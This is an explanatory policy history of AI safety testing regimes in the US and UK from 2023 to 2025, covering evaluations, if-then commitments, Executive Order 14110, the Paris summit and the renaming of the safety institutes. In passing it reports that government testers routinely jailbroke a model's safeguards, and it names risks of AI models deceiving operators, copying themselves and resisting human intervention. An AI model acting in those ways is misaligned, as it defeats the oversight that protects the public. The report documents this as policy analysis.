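# What became of testing-based AI safety policy after the political shift of 2025

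## The testing program as it stood at the end of 2024

Testing-based AI safety policy uses test results to determine how much caution developers of advanced AI must take to protect the public. Governments and companies test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. A developer whose model crosses a threshold set in advance must strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back until it can.

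Between 2023 and the end of 2024, testing-based AI safety became a working policy package in the United States, Britain and several other countries. This testing program combined tests for dangerous capabilities, government institutes to run them, and commitments that take effect when a result crosses a set threshold. Much of its support came from moderates in the debate over AI risk, who take catastrophic risk seriously but think testing and conditional limits can manage it without an immediate halt to AI development. Its oldest parts were little more than a year old when President Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025 and revoked the executive order that much of the American program was based on.

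### Tests and conditional commitments

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can cause harm, from alignment evaluations, which measure how inclined it is to do so. It proposed using the results to guide decisions about training, releasing and securing models.

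A capability evaluation can be quite simple. In autumn 2024 US government testers took 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges and gave them to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic. In tests of this type the model works in a virtual environment with a set of software tools, and takes one step after another until it solves the task or runs out of permitted steps. The testers then count the successes. Claude solved 32.5 percent, which is 13 of the 40, and the best comparison model solved 14, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency.)

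A score like that obliges a developer to act only if the developer has made a conditional commitment, also known as an if-then commitment: a promise of the form "if a model shows capability X, we will do Y before going further." Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" in his example is a tripwire capability. The model trips the wire if its advice would give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain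 its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is the hard part. The ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, give a control group only the laboratory, and see who produced a weapon, but it would be too dangerous to run. Researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory problems, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most testers in 2024 used far cheaper tests, such as biology or chemistry exam questions, that were deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy test would very probably fail the hard one, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score does not show that the model has reached the tripwire.

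Karnofsky also warned that testers may miss an ability because they prompted the model badly or gave it too few tools, or may credit it with an ability when it has only memorized similar problems from its training data. To avoid missing abilities, he recommended a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance. Because the tests are only approximate, he also suggested a buffer, with the promised safeguards starting when the model appears close to the tripwire in testing, before anyone can show that it has crossed it.

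### The moderates' case

The moderates were trying to solve a timing problem. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed, a problem that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". A conditional promise avoids the dispute over when dangerous models will arrive. Karnofsky reasoned that someone who expects them soon can expect serious protections soon, while someone who doubts they will ever arrive is agreeing to little more than the cost of running tests.

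Karnofsky also expected practical benefits. Evaluators would know what they were testing for. Companies would have a reason to hire security and safeguards staff before they were needed, and might begin to compete on safety. Most importantly, voluntary commitments would serve as prototypes for law. In September 2024 he sketched a sequence in which more institutions would publish commitments over the next year or two, followed by formal industry standards and outside audits. Regulators could then write rules based on what had proved workable, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now," or around autumn 2026.

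The companies called their own version of the idea a "responsible scaling policy." METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined one as a policy that specifies which capabilities a developer can safely handle with its current protections, and under what conditions further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient on their own, and so did the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an October 2023 post, Christiano argued that published policies would make regulation easier to win, because they inform officials about existing practice and make serious precautions look legitimate. He added that he would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had believed they made regulation harder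 to win.

Christiano thought that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately, and that a durable, global and enforced pause covering computer hardware would cut risk further than any company policy. But the world was not united behind a pause, and he thought that pausing large training runs in the West alone might push development into laxer jurisdictions and allow a faster catch-up later. He thought very good company policies, properly implemented, might reduce risk perhaps tenfold. He accepted that people could reasonably object to calling private companies "responsible" if they still imposed a 1 percent risk of extinction.

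Much of this case rests on a bet, which Christiano stated openly, that strong signs of dangerous capabilities will probably appear before a catastrophe does, and that developers will then either manage the danger or stop. A reader who replied to his post rejected the premise that anyone can manage the risks of further scaling, and predicted that the policies would create a perception of safety and help companies capture their regulators. Karnofsky conceded that testers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability entirely, and that careful companies could lose ground to careless ones. He suggested an escape clause for companies facing a rival that ignores the rules. His personal interests complicate his testimony. He disclosed in *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through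 his spouse, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) backed the American side of the program with a legal duty. The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models," meaning large models trained on broad data that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if it had safeguards against their use.

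Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing or planning to develop such a model. He used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents authority over industry for national defense. Companies had to describe their training activities and how they protected them, state who held the model's weights, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behavior. NIST had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until then, companies were to report any testing they had done on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing events, and self-replication.

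Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce settled on better criteria, the reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

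Crossing the threshold only triggered a reporting requirement. The reporting section set no maximum score for models and gave no official the power to stop a release.

### The two institutes and their first joint tests

Two new government bodies were responsible for the testing. Britain created its AI Safety Institute (hereafter the UK institute) in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. After Biden's order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST (hereafter the US center, because the government has since renamed it).

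In April 2024 the United States and the United Kingdom agreed to develop tests together, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. On August 29 the US AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the two companies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

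The institutes began with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running separate but complementary tests of its safeguards and of its skills in biology, cyberattack and software development. On most capability tests, it differed modestly from comparison models. As an AI agent asked to improve another machine-learning model, it averaged 57 percent of the best improvement humans had achieved, and the best comparison model averaged 48 percent. It scored well below human experts on most biology question sets, but sometimes beat the experts once the US testers connected it to bioinformatics tools. The safeguards did worst, as both institutes routinely got past the built-in protections with jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

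OpenAI's o1 followed in December, with specialists from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies assisting the US center. This time the two institutes' cyber results differed. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 18 of the US center's 40 challenges, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved, while the best comparison model solved 14. On the UK institute's own challenges, o1 solved 36 percent of the "apprentice" tasks and the best comparison model solved 46 percent. The tested version had trouble using software tools, so the testers built workarounds and warned that a version better adapted to tool use might score higher.

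Both institutes described these findings as preliminary and said their time and resources had been limited. The bigger limitation for policy was that the institutes compared each model with other models and published no threshold above which a model would be too dangerous to release. Anthropic and OpenAI received the findings before launch, but they became public four weeks after Claude's release and thirteen days after o1's.

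In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten founding members included Japan, Kenya and the European Union. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* describes a joint exercise the network had already run on Meta's Llama 3.1, which covered academic knowledge, invented answers and performance across languages, but not dangerous capabilities. The exercise was a pilot to test methods, and it showed that small differences in procedure could change the results. For the meeting, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million in funding for research on the problem of AI-generated content, such as fake images.

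### Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first company policy of this type in September 2023, working with METR, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). It defined safety levels with increasingly strict protections and promised to pause development if protections fell short, a promise the company dropped in February 2026. OpenAI graded its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It would release only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards were applied, and would develop further only those that scored high or lower. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but decided case by case which protections each level required.

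Governments then asked the rest of the industry to follow. At a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The framework had to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and describe what the company would do if a model reached them. A company that could not keep the risk below its threshold agreed not to develop or deploy the model at all.

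On paper, some of the largest companies in the field had committed to the moderates' program almost word for word. But the companies wrote the thresholds themselves, with government input only "as appropriate," and no regulator enforced the commitments. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international safety report, welcomed the commitments and said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

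### The veto of SB 1047

California came closest to providing such measures in the United States. State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have required safety testing of powerful models before public release, The Hill reported. Developers would also have had to keep the ability to shut their models down and submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

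Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used. He thought smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security." He wanted rules based on evidence and cited the US center's work as an example of how to gather it.

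The same objection applies to the computing threshold in Biden's order. A rule based on measured capability would have answered that objection, but the institutes that might have made the measurements had not yet published a joint test, and when they did, they called the results preliminary. So at the start of 2025, no US statute required any developer to test a frontier model.

### Six components

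The program had six components, and any of them could last or lapse without the others.

1. Access to models before release. This depended on company consent. Anthropic had let the UK institute test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024, but the US center's two agreements left out other frontier developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

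2. Breadth of the risks tested. The UK AI Safety Institute worked on cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards. A new American taskforce under the US center planned to add nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that might deserve tripwires of their own.

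3. Published results. The institutes put out summaries and technical reports on both joint tests, though the UK institute withheld its biology findings each time. The US center's agreements with the companies made no provision for public transparency.

4. Thresholds. Biden's order counted computing operations and the companies described capabilities. Governments had only agreed to begin work on thresholds of their own: 27 countries undertook in Seoul to develop shared ones, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*.

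5. Consequences when a model crosses a threshold. In the United States these existed only as company promises, which the companies could revise.

6. Independent institutions with staff and money. Both institutes were government offices, free of the companies but dependent on their own governments. The US center had no founding statute, and it borrowed specialists from other agencies for some of its most sensitive tests.

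## January and February 2025: the revoked order and the Paris summit

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda to be revoked. The AI order is the 59th, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening paragraph criticizes diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. As Frazier (2025) noted the next day in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, the revocation kept a campaign promise.

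Trump gave his reasons on January 23 in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He described the earlier policies as barriers to American innovation and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." He also wanted AI systems free from ideological bias. Apart from citing the title of Biden's order, the order does not mention AI safety or testing.

The January 23 order directed the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might obstruct the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those measures, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. The advisers also had 180 days, until July 22, to write an AI action plan.

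### What lapsed and what remained

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. Revoking one cancels the instruction, but it does not change the underlying statutes or automatically undo work that agencies have finished. The practical effect would therefore "vary depending on the measure," the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in *AI tug-of-war*.

The requirement that companies give the government their safety test results ended immediately, and work on the related regulation stopped, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commerce Department had published a draft of that regulation four months earlier, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), but never finished it. The draft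 would have turned Biden's instruction into a standing rule. Developers and owners of computing clusters above the thresholds would have filed quarterly reports that included their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

The loss of the reporting duty was small in some respects. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) pointed out that the duty was so narrow that it might not apply to most AI systems. The duty had also never let officials stop a release. But it was the only part of the American program that was mandatory for developers, and it covered large labs that had no agreement with the US center. Frazier gave Google as an example. After January 20, the government had no standing way to learn what Google's tests had found unless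 Google chose to share the results.

Trump did not change the Defense Production Act, the statute Biden had relied on, and both of his orders preserve the powers that agencies hold by law. A later president could have tried to require the reports again without asking Congress.

The US center survived the revocation, although early coverage was unclear about this. The summary at the top of Frazier's article said the revocation reversed the creation of infrastructure for testing frontier models. That goes further than the text of Trump's orders, neither of which mentions the center. The center had been set up separately and had its own legal foundation, as *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* explained, but the Conference Board, the business research group that published it, could not tell whether the center would continue. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump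 Repeals EO* (2025) also described its future as uncertain. The center had about 30 employees at the time, in Washington and San Francisco.

They had reason to worry. No statute had established the center, so the Commerce Department could rename, redirect or close it, and the review ordered on January 23 gave officials an opportunity to do so.

The center's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also remained, since they did not depend on the reporting duty. NIST's completed guidance remained too, and Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP that finished work would probably stay in place unless agencies moved to replace it. The revocation therefore removed the compulsory part of the federal program and left the voluntary parts in place at the discretion of an administration that had just announced different priorities.

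### The agenda in Paris

The international side of the program faced its own challenge less than three weeks later, at the AI Action Summit that France and India hosted in Paris on February 10 and 11.

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, had focused on the risks of frontier models. According to Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, it produced a declaration by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and a decision to commission an international scientific report on AI risk. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda but kept safety at the center. At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union promised to set up institutes and link them in a network.

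President Emmanuel Macron widened the agenda much further. The Paris program had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The day before the opening, Macron also announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure in France. The summit left frontier risk largely to side events, some of them about the loss of human control over AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

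The sixteen companies that had signed the Seoul commitments were still due to deliver their safety frameworks by the Paris summit (a later section covers which ones did). The network of institutes had planned to draw up a roadmap leading to the summit. The US center was the network's first chair, as NIST had announced in November.

The administration canceled the Paris trips of officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including the center's representatives, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and neither the center nor the two departments had commented when it published. The White House confirmed that two people from its science office would attend, principal deputy director Lynne Parker and senior AI adviser Sriram Krishnan. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation.

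### The Vance speech

Vance opened his February 11 speech by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard, that the administration would resist excessive regulation, that American systems would be free of ideological bias, and that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them. He drew the most direct contrast with Bletchley midway through the speech, when he said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

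Vance argued that restricting AI now would paralyze a promising technology and unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. He said those companies were very often the ones demanding the most aggressive regulation. When a dominant company asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company.

The Trump administration shared that suspicion with one of Paul Christiano's critics, who had raised it in 2023 against the companies' own safety policies.

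But the record of 2024 fits Vance's account badly. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed California's SB 1047. Nor did Biden's reporting duty threaten the startups and graduate students Vance said he wanted to protect, because hardly any of them could afford a training run large enough to trigger it. (The lower threshold for biological models might have caught a few.)

Vance accepted that some AI capabilities are dangerous. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people." Near the end he described holding one of the Marquis de Lafayette's swords, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. Concerns about safety did not all "go out the window," he added, "but focus matters." He did not mention testing, the US center or the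 promises companies had made in Seoul. The danger he described came mainly from who held the technology, whereas the institutes had been set up to help judge whether a given model was safe to release.

Vance aimed much of the rest of his speech at Europe. He complained about the European Union's rules on online content and privacy and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Associated Press (2025) described a three-way rift in which the United States favored a hands-off approach, Europe favored strict rules, and China sought rapid expansion through state-backed companies.

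### The declaration and the two governments that did not sign

The summit closed with a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet." The office of the Prime Minister of Canada published the text with its 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. They set out six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
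- ensuring that it is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration;
- shaping the future of work;
- making AI sustainable;
- strengthening international cooperation.

They announced a platform for public-interest AI projects and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

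In the Paris summit statement, safety appears as one adjective in a list, as one item in a call for "global reflection," and in one short paragraph. In that paragraph the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities, thresholds or safety institutes, or record which companies had met the deadline that fell at the Paris meeting. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, Ali Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, pointed out that the statement also omits the International AI Safety Report, which was commissioned at Bletchley and whose final version came out shortly before the Paris summit.

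The United States and Britain did not sign, and their reasons seem to have been different. According to Torchio, the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. The published text mentions the last two but not existential risk, so if Torchio's account is accurate, that objection must have concerned an earlier draft.

A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the initiative was not in the country's interest, Torchio reported. *Nobody wants to talk about AI safety* gives a more specific reason, that the British thought the declaration dealt inadequately with global governance and national security. Taken at face value, this was a complaint that the declaration did too little. Torchio read both refusals as signs that international agreement was cracking under the pressure of Trump's politics.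 That may also be right, since governments don't always state all their reasons.

Whatever the motives, the refusals to sign were awkward for the testing program, because they came from the United States and the United Kingdom, the governments behind the first joint tests. The other eight of the ten founding members of the network of safety institutes signed. China, which had not joined the Seoul pledges on safety institutes, also signed, but the Paris text committed it to much less.

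### Reactions

Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity." It expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, and it wanted the next summit to focus on democracies' lead over authoritarian states, security risks and economic disruption. In the part of its statement closest to the moderates' program, Anthropic asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' published safety plans and to help measure risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI autonomy, with outside evaluators also taking part. It did not ask governments to set the thresholds or decide what should happen when a model crossed one.

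Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was blunter on the Hard Fork podcast. He predicted that in 2026 and 2027 people would look back at the Paris summit, and said that "some people are going to look like fools" (Reece, 2025).

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme AI risk, had urged countries not to sign the declaration, calling it vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. Its president, Max Tegmark, objected that the text ignored a scientific and political consensus about smarter-than-human AI, Knott reports. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused Macron of turning a safety summit into a showcase for French startups. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the meeting amounted to coordination against AI safety.

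The organizers wanted the summit to cover more than safety. France and India had run a working group on AI governance for seven months, with 29 states, six international organizations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described a deliberately "broad lens" covering subjects from technical standards to public policy, with safety frameworks as one among several. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also argued for breadth. In a speech that the United Nations published, he said that a few companies and countries held the power of AI while most developing nations were "left out in the cold."

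Some academics were glad to see the old agenda go. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats, although they too thought the summit had missed an opportunity. MacCarthy (2025) also approved of the change, in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*.

The declaration covered energy, jobs, culture and digital divides, but not the safety institutes or whether the companies had kept their Seoul promises. A wider agenda was reasonable, since a summit that invites a hundred countries can hardly spend two days on the dangers of models that a handful of companies build. But that does not explain the omissions, because the signatories could easily have added a sentence on either, and their own working group had counted safety frameworks as part of the subject.

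Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, read Vance's speech more hopefully. In *Emergency blog post*, which he wrote in a hurry at the airport, he inferred that the administration might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, provided that large companies did not control them, though he admitted that he was reading between the lines. He also responded to the point about incumbents, arguing that company leaders kept warning of catastrophic risks even though they had little to gain from alarming this administration, and that the international scientific report seemed well protected from industry influence.

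Brundage was most encouraged by Vance's promise to guard AI technology against theft. He wrote that safety had acquired a bad name in some circles, and that security, in some respects "the new safety," might last longer because it was less ideological. He meant protecting model weights and secrets from foreign spies, a narrower job than testing what a model can do. Within days, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

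## February to June 2025: two safety institutes are renamed

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, three days after Vance spoke in Paris. The US center kept its name until June 3, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most of the US center's staff nearly lost their jobs between the two announcements. The center took a third name in autumn 2026.

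### The British institute's old and new remits

The institute's original remit comes from DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Kyle later ran. The institute would test advanced models, research ways to make them safer, and circulate findings among governments, companies and academics. It expected its early tests to cover four areas:

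- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, chemical or biological science, and disinformation;
- societal impacts, such as manipulation, privacy harms and biased answers;
- the strength of a model's safeguards;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

The department included safety and security in the institute's scope from the start. It also said the institute was not a regulator and would not certify any model as safe.

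In Munich, Kyle added work on crime and defense to the institute's remit. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The team's work would include the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and draw on expertise from the National Cyber Security Centre. The department also narrowed the institute's work, announcing that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech."

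Kyle nevertheless insisted in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change." He went further in a written statement to Parliament on February 24, *AI Security Institute* (2025), claiming that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on."

The institute's publications contradict him on bias. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes a test that its staff built. They invented profiles of teenagers with various interests and personalities and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend a career to each one. Then they checked whether the advice changed with the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time and a historian 4 percent. With less affluent parents,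 the figures were 13 and 74 percent. The institute said it was still expanding this work. In November 2024, *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, still listed "the impacts on society" among the five subjects of its tests.

Kyle had a better case about the institute's emphasis. The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not covered bias, and Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute from the beginning, also maintained that its focus had always been security. The institute seems to have done real bias testing, which had become marginal by the time Kyle ruled it out.

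It was unclear whether the UK institute would still work on some related subjects. In *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that the British had explicitly dropped disinformation too, but the press release mentions only bias and freedom of speech. The UK AI Security Institute has since listed human influence and societal resilience among its research areas.

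The Munich press release does not mention loss of control, which matters more to the moderates. Kyle (2025) returned to it ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and wrote that the country must not ignore them. In the parliamentary statement he called the institute critical to that mission. The institute therefore kept the subject, but as a future risk, and Kyle announced no new team or partner for it as he had for crime.

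The letter also said that other parts of Kyle's department would handle bias, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. Kyle had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed." (An open model is one whose weights anyone can download.) The 2023 remit already covered open models, so what was new was the emphasis on where a model came from. In the parliamentary statement, Kyle praised American companies for taking security seriously and added that Britain had to scrutinize all models, whatever their country of origin.

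In all three documents, Kyle said nothing about a plan to give the institute a statutory basis. Ilott and Leung had called the plan critical and expected it to bring the institute more power and independence.

### The staffing scare at the US center

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left on February 5, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). NIST had also lost its director at the start of the year, and Trump had not nominated a successor.

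On February 19, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15 percent of its workforce. The list reportedly included more than half the staff of the semiconductor subsidy program created by the CHIPS Act, and Axios expected the dismissals to gut the AI Safety Institute. They were part of the government-wide cuts led by Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE. Those cuts affected probationary employees, typically people in their first year at an agency, and most of the institute's staff were probationary because it was so new. Axios (2025) could not tell whether officials objected to the institute's work or had picked the people who were easiest to fire.

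Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, told Meyer that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to notice when AI was likely to create nuclear and biological risks. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official, told Axios that Trump and Lutnick would need technical staff to carry out their policy even if they wanted a different one. Lutnick had given some reason to think he agreed. At his confirmation hearing, he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and said he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI like the agency's cybersecurity standards.

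The cuts turned out much smaller. On March 3 NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the CHIPS offices, and Axios (2025) reported that none were technical staff.

NIST had also begun to change the cooperative research agreement that outside scientists sign to work with the center. According to Smith (2025), drawing on a report in Wired, NIST had removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these scientists and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness." In the earlier version, NIST had encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs.

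The new wording echoed Trump's January 23 order. In April, Whitford (2025) found in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive against ideological bias had started to reach government scientists and their partners. NIST kept the word "bias", which the British had taken off their institute's list, but gave it a political meaning. The agreement governed outside partners, however, so it doesn't show that the center's own testers changed their methods. When NIST expanded and renamed the partners' consortium in May 2026, its task groups still included one on bias and one on chemical and biological security, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026).

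Some members of Congress had supported renaming the center before Trump took office, and in February Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, promised to reintroduce a bill calling it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The administration's first choice of name kept the word "safety." Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that an early draft of the press release gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries.

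### Lutnick's list and the old mission

Lutnick previewed his thinking at an awards ceremony on May 27, in remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He described a place where people could ask whether someone had checked a model and whether it was safe, and said "we're not going to regulate it."

A week later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the center six tasks. The earlier mission, which Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had published in May 2024, started from the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science (summarized in U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*).

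| Function | Raimondo, May 2024 | Lutnick, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test advanced models for potential and emerging risks | Lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | Not among the stated goals | Compare American and adversary systems; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
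| Guidance | Guidelines on evaluation and on reducing risk | Guidelines on security; help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| Companies | Work with industry, alongside civil society | Sign voluntary agreements and serve as industry's main point of contact in government |
| Other countries | Build a network of safety institutes and coordinate with it | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of international standards |

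Most of the testing work carried over. The center would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, test whether AI models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, and draw on expertise from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. The center already had a taskforce on military and nuclear risks in 2024, so the emphasis on national security was not new.

The word "demonstrable" on the list is ambiguous. It could mean risks that a tester can measure, which the center was already measuring, or risks that have already caused visible harm. The second reading would rule out most of the testing program, because a tripwire is meant to detect a capability before anyone uses it. Lutnick also left out autonomy and deception, which Biden's order had treated as serious dangers, although "such as" leaves the center room to test for them.

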